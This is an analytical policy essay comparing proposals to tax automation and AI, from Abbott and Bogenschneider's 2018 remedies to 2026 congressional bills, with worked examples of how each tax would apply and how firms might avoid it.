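Some firms would owe no automation tax even if the Treasury attributed every layoff correctly. If a tenth of a company's 1,200 employees quit each year, it can automate 120 jobs in a year by not replacing them. To cover part of this gap, legislators drafting California's bill included a requirement that employers report when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. They changed the required link from "due to" AI to "directly and primarily due to" it, and then to "caused in whole by" it. Finally, they dropped the notice and asked instead for a state report on AI and hiring by January 2028.

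New York's legislature went further in June 2026, passing a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026)). Lawmakers were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to act on it in early September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). The reports could show that hiring has slowed without any layoffs, but it is even harder to tell whether automation is the reason a job went unfilled than whether it is the reason a job was lost.

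A company that relies on machines from the start has no one to lay off, so it would owe no automation tax. An older manufacturer that automated to catch up with it would owe the tax. Abbott and Bogenschneider note that Detroit's three largest companies had a combined market value of $36 billion and employed 1.2 million people in 1990, while Silicon Valley's three largest were worth $1.09 trillion and employed 137,000 in 2014.

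### The corporate self-employment tax

The corporate self-employment tax could apply to these firms because it depends on profits and pay, not layoffs. Self-employed people pay both the employer's and the employee's share of payroll tax, as if they had paid themselves a wage. Abbott and Bogenschneider would similarly have a company that uses machines pay a substitute for the payroll taxes that it and its workers would have owed if people had done the work.

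The company would divide its profits by its total employee pay. If the result exceeded a Treasury threshold based on industry standards, "backup withholding" could apply to its profits. Under current US law, backup withholding means that a bank or other payer holds back part of a payment and sends it to the IRS. Profits are what remains of many payments after costs, so no single payer could withhold tax on them. The company would probably have to pay the tax itself in instalments, as it does with corporate income tax.

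Abbott and Bogenschneider want the total to match the payroll taxes avoided, but they give no formula for getting from the ratio to a tax bill. One possible formula is:

Missing pay = (profit ÷ threshold ratio) − actual pay

Tax = 15.3% × missing pay, or zero if missing pay is negative

The technology analyst William Meisel had proposed a similar "payroll tax on computers", but its rate would rise with a firm's sales per employee. He recommended counting only sales and staff within the country that levied the tax. The table below compares the two taxes for two invented firms, assuming a 1% charge on sales under Meisel's plan and a threshold ratio of 1 under the corporate self-employment tax.

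| | Retailer | Software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $1,000m | $200m |
| Profit | $20m | $80m |
| Employee pay | $100m | $60m |
| Staff | 2,500 | 500 |
| Sales per employee | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 1% charge on sales | $10m | $2m |
| Charge as share of profit | 50% | 2.5% |
| Ratio of profit to pay | 0.2 | 1.33 |
| Missing pay | None | $20m |
| Corporate self-employment tax | $0 | $3.06m |

Sales per employee cannot distinguish these firms. Most of the retailer's sales revenue goes to its suppliers, so a small charge on sales takes half its profit. Abbott and Bogenschneider rejected Meisel's measure for this reason, citing discount retailers with high sales and thin margins. But the tax under their own measure depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold ratio of 0.5, the software firm would owe $15.3 million, five times as much, and at 1.5 it would owe nothing.

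Meisel preferred sales because companies can manipulate profits more easily. If the software firm paid a $20 million royalty to its own subsidiary in the Cayman Islands, its US profit would fall to $60 million, the same as its pay, and its $3.06 million tax would disappear. Its sales would still be $200 million. Bogenschneider later wrote that multinationals have considerable latitude to shift income in this way and that the threat of an audit is only a "semi-permeable barrier". Meisel was right about manipulation, but that does not make sales the better base, because the charge on the retailer would be wrong even if no figures were manipulated. Adding royalties and similar payments to foreign affiliates back into profit would deal with this example more directly.

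The tax should also use the profit in a company's financial statements instead of its taxable profit. Suppose the software firm spends $20 million on robots and deducts the whole cost at once. Its taxable profit falls to $60 million, and it owes no corporate self-employment tax in the year it automates. In its financial statements, the firm would spread the cost over the life of the robots, so its profit in any one year would fall by much less.

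Companies could also change the pay side of the ratio. If the software firm gave its executives $10 million in bonuses, its profit and pay would both be about $70 million, and it would owe nothing without hiring anyone. The executives would owe income tax on the bonuses, but little or no extra Social Security tax if their salaries were already above the annual wage cap. Counting each person's pay only up to that cap would close most of this loophole.

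Outsourcing, by contrast, could raise a firm's tax without any automation. If the software firm moved 100 employees, who earn $12 million in total, to a contractor that charged $12 million, its profit would not change but its own pay would fall to $48 million. Its tax would rise from $3.06 million to about $4.9 million, although the same people were doing the same work and the contractor was paying payroll tax on their wages. Meisel's measure has the same flaw, because sales per employee would rise from $400,000 to $500,000. The Treasury could give the firm credit for its contractors' domestic payroll, but would need payroll figures from every contractor. A merger could remove the tax. If the software firm bought the retailer, their combined profit of $100 million would be well below the threshold, because their combined pay would be $160 million.

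High profits can also have causes unrelated to automation. For example, if higher oil prices raised an oil producer's profit from $40 million to $80 million while its payroll stayed at $60 million, it would owe $3.06 million without having replaced any workers. A drug company with a valuable patent could be in the same position. Conversely, a heavily automated firm in a competitive market may have to pass its savings on to customers, and would then owe little or nothing.

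Industry thresholds would help with industries that have always been unusually profitable, but they would have to stay fixed as firms automate. If the Treasury used the current industry average, the threshold would rise as the industry replaced workers and became more profitable. Firms could then automate together without exceeding it. A threshold based on a year before the industry automated would avoid this, but an industry that was automated from the start has no such year.

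## Choosing between the options: revenue, avoidance, investment and innovation

In 2018, Abbott and Bogenschneider recommended "some combination" of their five remedies but did not rank them. Their only advice about what to combine was that Congress should not raise the corporate tax rate alone. Two years later, Bogenschneider rated the five in four categories, along with six other proposals for taxing robots.

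### Bogenschneider's ratings

| Remedy | Neutral | Avoidability | Incentives | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowing deductions | No | Moderate | Poor | Moderate |
| Automation tax | Yes | Low | Poor | Moderate |
| Preferences for human workers | Yes | Not applicable | Excellent | Negative |
| Corporate self-employment tax | Yes | Low | Poor | High |
| Higher corporate tax rate | No | High | Excellent | Moderate |

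Low avoidability is good because firms cannot easily rearrange their affairs to escape the tax. By "incentives", Bogenschneider means whether a firm gets tax deductions for investing, whereas economists would normally ask whether a tax makes production more or less efficient. For example, a firm that is already profitable in South Korea can deduct the cost of a new automated factory there, but by his account the deduction would be worth nothing in Panama. He describes the ratings as his preliminary views and no substitute for an empirical study.

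Several of Bogenschneider's ratings are hard to reconcile with the 2018 article. Abbott and Bogenschneider proposed disallowing deductions to reverse automation's tax advantages, yet Bogenschneider now rates disallowance as not neutral and does not explain the change. Both positions can be right, since disallowing part of a deduction can restore neutrality, while disallowing all of it goes well beyond that. He rates a higher corporate tax rate "excellent" for incentives because it makes deductions for robots more valuable, which the 2018 article counted as a drawback. A good rating for incentives is therefore a reason for caution for anyone who wants to slow automation.

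The avoidability ratings are also doubtful. Bogenschneider thinks companies can easily avoid a higher corporate rate, mainly by moving profit abroad. He rates the avoidability of the corporate self-employment tax as low, but that tax also depends on profit, so a royalty payment to a Cayman Islands subsidiary would reduce both. He gives the automation tax the same low rating, although firms could avoid it by not replacing people who leave, or by denying that automation caused their layoffs.

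Taken at face value, the ratings narrow the choice. The corporate self-employment tax is at least as good as disallowance and the automation tax in every category, and it raises more revenue. A tax on the salary that a robot would have earned as a person, which was not among the original five proposals, does better still. Bogenschneider rates it the same as the corporate self-employment tax except on incentives, where it does better with a rating of "moderate". Of the original five, only preferences for workers and a higher corporate rate have excellent incentives, and they complement each other because the preferences lose revenue and the higher rate raises it.

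### Abbott's later preference

In June 2019, Abbott debated robot taxes with Ryan Avent, an economics columnist for *The Economist*, at a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to Somers, in *The case for taxing robots — or not*, Abbott said a robot tax really means that "we need to tax capital more than we're taxing labor". That goes beyond neutrality between the two, although he also spoke of levelling the playing field. He suggested higher taxes on very profitable companies that rely heavily on automation, but conceded that governments can raise taxes on capital only so far.

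Avent agreed that some of the tax burden should move from labour to capital but opposed taxing robots. He argued that automation was destroying far fewer jobs than people expected, and that Japan, Germany and South Korea had record employment despite their many robots. He won more of the audience's votes.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Pay Taxes?*, a chapter of his book *The Reasonable Robot*, Abbott (2020) prefers lowering taxes on human workers and raising corporate and capital taxes. This has a large practical advantage over the automation tax and disallowance, because nobody has to define a robot or decide why a firm laid off its staff. But it also taxes capital that replaces no one and subsidises jobs that no machine threatens.

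The main difficulty with Abbott's proposal to replace employers' payroll contributions with higher taxes on capital is the size of the tax increase required. On the 2015 figures that Abbott and Bogenschneider used, Congress would have needed a corporate rate of about 85% instead of 35% to pay for repealing the contributions, even if no company changed its behaviour. Cutting them by one percentage point of wages would have required raising the corporate rate by about six and a half points. Higher taxes on dividends and capital gains could raise part of the money, but Congress could afford only a modest version of the proposal.

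### Whether investment would move abroad

The standard objection to all such taxes is that capital can leave a country much more easily than workers can. The tax scholar Joachim Englisch, whom Bogenschneider quotes, wrote in 2018 that extra taxes on robots would probably make a country "significantly less attractive as an investment location". Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation makes the same argument in the think tank's *The Case Against Taxing Robots*. He argues that high business taxes had little effect on where companies invested until the late 1970s, but that container shipping and global supply chains have since made investment mobile. Taiwan, for instance, has offered companies credits of up to 20% of what they invest in certain equipment and technology.

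Abbott and Bogenschneider accept that if one country disallowed deductions for robots, multinationals might invest elsewhere. They add that the investment would go to another high-tax country, because a deduction is worth nothing where the tax rate is zero. Bogenschneider later claimed that capital generally flows towards high taxes.

Whether he is right depends on how much of the resulting income a company can move. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and will earn income worth $120,000 today, and its owner already has enough profit in the country to deduct the whole cost at once. The table shows the owner's after-tax gain.

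| Share of the robot's income moved to a country with no tax | 0% tax rate | 21% tax rate | 35% tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $15,800 | $13,000 |
| Half | $20,000 | $28,400 | $34,000 |
| All | $20,000 | $41,000 | $55,000 |

Higher taxes make the investment less attractive if all the income stays where the robot is, as Englisch and Atkinson say, but more attractive once the owner can move more than a sixth of the income, as Bogenschneider says. This is a poor reason to raise the rate, because at 35%, with all the income moved, the government gives up $35,000 to attract the robot and collects nothing from it. It would subsidise automation and lose revenue, the two things Abbott and Bogenschneider set out to stop.

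Disallowance is more exposed to competition between countries. If a country with a 21% rate allowed no deduction, an owner who paid tax there on all the robot's income would lose $5,200. The owner would make $15,800 on the same robot in another country with the same rate and an ordinary deduction.

Bogenschneider's evidence that capital flows to high-tax places is weak. He observes that growth happens in places such as California, London and Frankfurt and not in Caribbean tax havens. But California, London and Frankfurt also have large markets and skilled workers, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if one of them raised its taxes. He also wrote that South Korea did not appear to have suffered from cutting its tax credit for automation. The later finding that robot installations there fell makes that claim harder to defend, though it is not evidence that the robots went abroad.

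Atkinson cites better evidence, but on a slightly different question. Eric Zwick and James Mahon found that accelerated deductions in the United States raised investment in eligible equipment, relative to other capital, by 10.4% in 2001–2004 and by 16.9% in 2008–2010. Firms respond to deductions, so removing them would probably reduce investment. The same result supports Abbott and Bogenschneider's claim that the tax system encourages firms to buy machines. The 2017 tax act is a less useful test because it lowered the corporate rate, which made deductions worth less, and also allowed full expensing, which let firms claim them sooner. Any change in investment could reflect either provision.

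Countries could reduce the risk by acting together. Xavier Oberson, a law professor at the University of Geneva, says in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* that a tax on AI should be global. He expects countries to take many years to agree, as they did on a minimum corporate tax, and wants governments to study the question now.

### Average and marginal rates

Abbott and Bogenschneider believe that economists overstate the harm from taxing companies because economists model only the marginal rate. Abbott and Bogenschneider put the average rate for large corporations at about 20%, and lower still for many technology companies. A standard model can predict large benefits from cutting a company's effective rate from 2% to 1%, but they think other considerations drive investment when taxes are so low. They also object that such models leave out the tax increase workers would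 face if the government had to replace the lost revenue.

Recent figures fit their description. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, Ramzanali (2026) reports effective federal rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, against a statutory rate of 21%. If Congress raised the statutory rate to 35% and these companies' taxable income stayed the same, Amazon's effective rate would rise to only about 2.3% and Alphabet's to about 13%, before any credits. To collect more from them, Congress would do better to limit their deductions and credits.

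A company may have a low average tax rate because it invests heavily in whatever the tax code lets it deduct, so a low rate does not show that tax has little influence on its investment.

### Effects on innovation

Atkinson's main argument against neutrality is that investment in machines benefits people other than the investor. Workers who learn to use new equipment take that knowledge to their next employer. Communications technology becomes more useful to each firm as more of its partners adopt it. ITIF cites research suggesting that companies receive only about half of the total return from new capital equipment, and concludes that governments should subsidise such investment. Atkinson wanted Congress to make full expensing permanent, which it did in 2025, and to add an investment tax credit.

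Whether a tax break is wasteful depends on the size of these spillovers. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and would be worth $95,000 to its owner. With a tax advantage of $6,000, the firm buys it. If nobody else benefits, society loses $5,000. If other firms and workers gain another $95,000, society is $90,000 better off. The studies that Atkinson cites cover equipment or information technology in general, not machines that replace workers, so they don't show which case is typical of robots. The argument about workers who change jobs also applies to training, and would justify tax relief for employers that train people.

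Bogenschneider replies that firms may already have invested too much in robots because the tax system favours them. A study that Atkinson describes gives this some support. In 1979 the economists Lawrence Summers and Alan Auerbach estimated that a 12% investment credit would increase the stock of equipment by 18%, but would also raise interest rates and prevent the building of about a million homes. They advised Congress to abolish the credit. Atkinson thinks they were wrong to value housing over growth, but their result shows that money for extra machines has to be diverted from other uses. Bogenschneider also claims that capital already takes much of the return that workers earn, but he gives no measurement of this.

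He also argues that large companies crowd out small ones. When Starbucks expanded in Europe, local coffee shops closed. He thinks this was partly because they could not move profits abroad and paid effective tax rates several times higher than Starbucks did. In his view, the harm from crowding out probably exceeds the benefit of spillovers "at least some of the time". This is a good argument for stopping multinationals from shifting profits, but a weak one for a robot tax, which would also fall on a small firm that bought a machine to compete with a larger one.

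### When a robot tax is optimal

João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles reached a narrower conclusion in a 2018 working paper that Bogenschneider quotes. In their economic model, a robot tax is optimal only while automation is partial. Robots compete with people in routine jobs, and as robots become cheaper, wages in those jobs fall. Taxing robots supports these wages and gives the government another way to reduce inequality. For example, if a robot can do a job for $30,000 a year, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than that. A 10% tax on the robot would let the wage rise to $33,000. Once automation is complete, there are no routine workers left to protect, and the tax only distorts production.

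This supports a temporary tax to reduce inequality, whereas Abbott and Bogenschneider wanted a tax to raise revenue. The need for revenue would be greatest when automation had gone furthest, which is when the model implies that robots should no longer be taxed. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, Wenger's 2026 brief for the research organisation RAND, puts taxes on labour at two-thirds of federal revenue, so a government that lost most of them would have to tax something else.

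In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that AI able to do virtually all valuable work could erode taxes on both wages and human consumption. In *Future tax policy*, a Brookings article based on the paper, they advise governments to distinguish AI services that people consume, such as a household's chatbot subscription, from AI that firms use as productive capital, such as a factory's control software. They think it may eventually become desirable to tax the resources that highly capable AI systems accumulate. None of the five remedies distinguishes consumption from production, and all of them tax or subsidise firms' choices about how to produce.

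### The proposals of 2026

Lawmakers have mostly turned from taxing employers that automate to taxing the companies that sell AI. On August 7, 2026, Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens they sell or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%, and the money would create jobs in areas like housing and child care.

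A tax on revenue reaches companies that a tax on profit would miss. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Neither a higher corporate rate nor the corporate self-employment tax would therefore raise anything from them. The self-employment tax could still apply to a profitable insurer that used their models instead of clerks.

*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) presents the tax as a way to help cancel the tax break for automating a job. At the starting rates, it would cancel very little of that break. If an employer replaced a clerk on $60,000 with an AI service that cost $10,000 a year, and the AI company passed on the whole 3% tax, the employer would pay an extra $300 but save $4,590 in payroll tax. Linking the rate to unemployment avoids having to investigate individual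 layoffs, but the tax would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI.

Casar keeps part of the automation tax for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The company using the model would pay, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would again have to decide why a company employs fewer people.

Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill on September 24 to create an "AI Horizon Fund" for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes new taxes on digital advertising, AI use and AI firms' "excess profits". The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, which it would repay over time. The bill had no co-sponsors the day after its introduction. Like the corporate self-employment tax, the excess profits tax targets unusually profitable firms, but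 it covers AI firms rather than employers in general.

Ramzanali lists 34 taxes, including some that closely resemble most of the five remedies, but doesn't recommend any of them over the others. The list doesn't include the corporate self-employment tax, and the closest entry is a windfall profits tax.

| Remedy of 2018 | Nearest form in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowing deductions | Senator Ron Wyden's plan to limit tax benefits for new data centres | Proposed in August |
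| Automation tax | Casar's charge on firms that use open-weight models to cut workforce costs; a layoff tax on Ramzanali's list | Casar's bill introduced in August |
| Preferences for human workers | A credit for 30% of AI training costs, up to $2,500 per employee a year, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler | Proposed in the House |
| Corporate self-employment tax | Kelly's tax on AI firms' excess profits | Introduced in September |
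| Higher corporate tax rate | Corporate tax increases on Ramzanali's list | In neither Casar's bill nor Kelly's |

Wyden's version of disallowance is easier to apply than the original because a data centre is easier to identify than a robot, but it would miss an employer that automates with rented software. Tokens, like robots, are hard to define. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubts that officials could say what one token is, since software can divide and rearrange data without limit.

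Analysts are more interested than legislators in general taxes on capital. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers are debating which tax to adopt before saying what it should achieve. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, Gordon and Patel would strengthen taxes on capital income instead of singling out AI, and their options include higher corporate and capital gains rates. Their proposal is close to Abbott's 2020 position but lacks its matching tax cut for workers.

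Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, disputes the premise that the tax code undertaxes capital relative to labour. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, argues for the Tax Foundation that Congress should avoid special taxes on AI and move towards taxing consumption. Muresianu would also reform unemployment insurance and the tax treatment of worker training, two areas on which Abbott and Bogenschneider's critics might agree with them.

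Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
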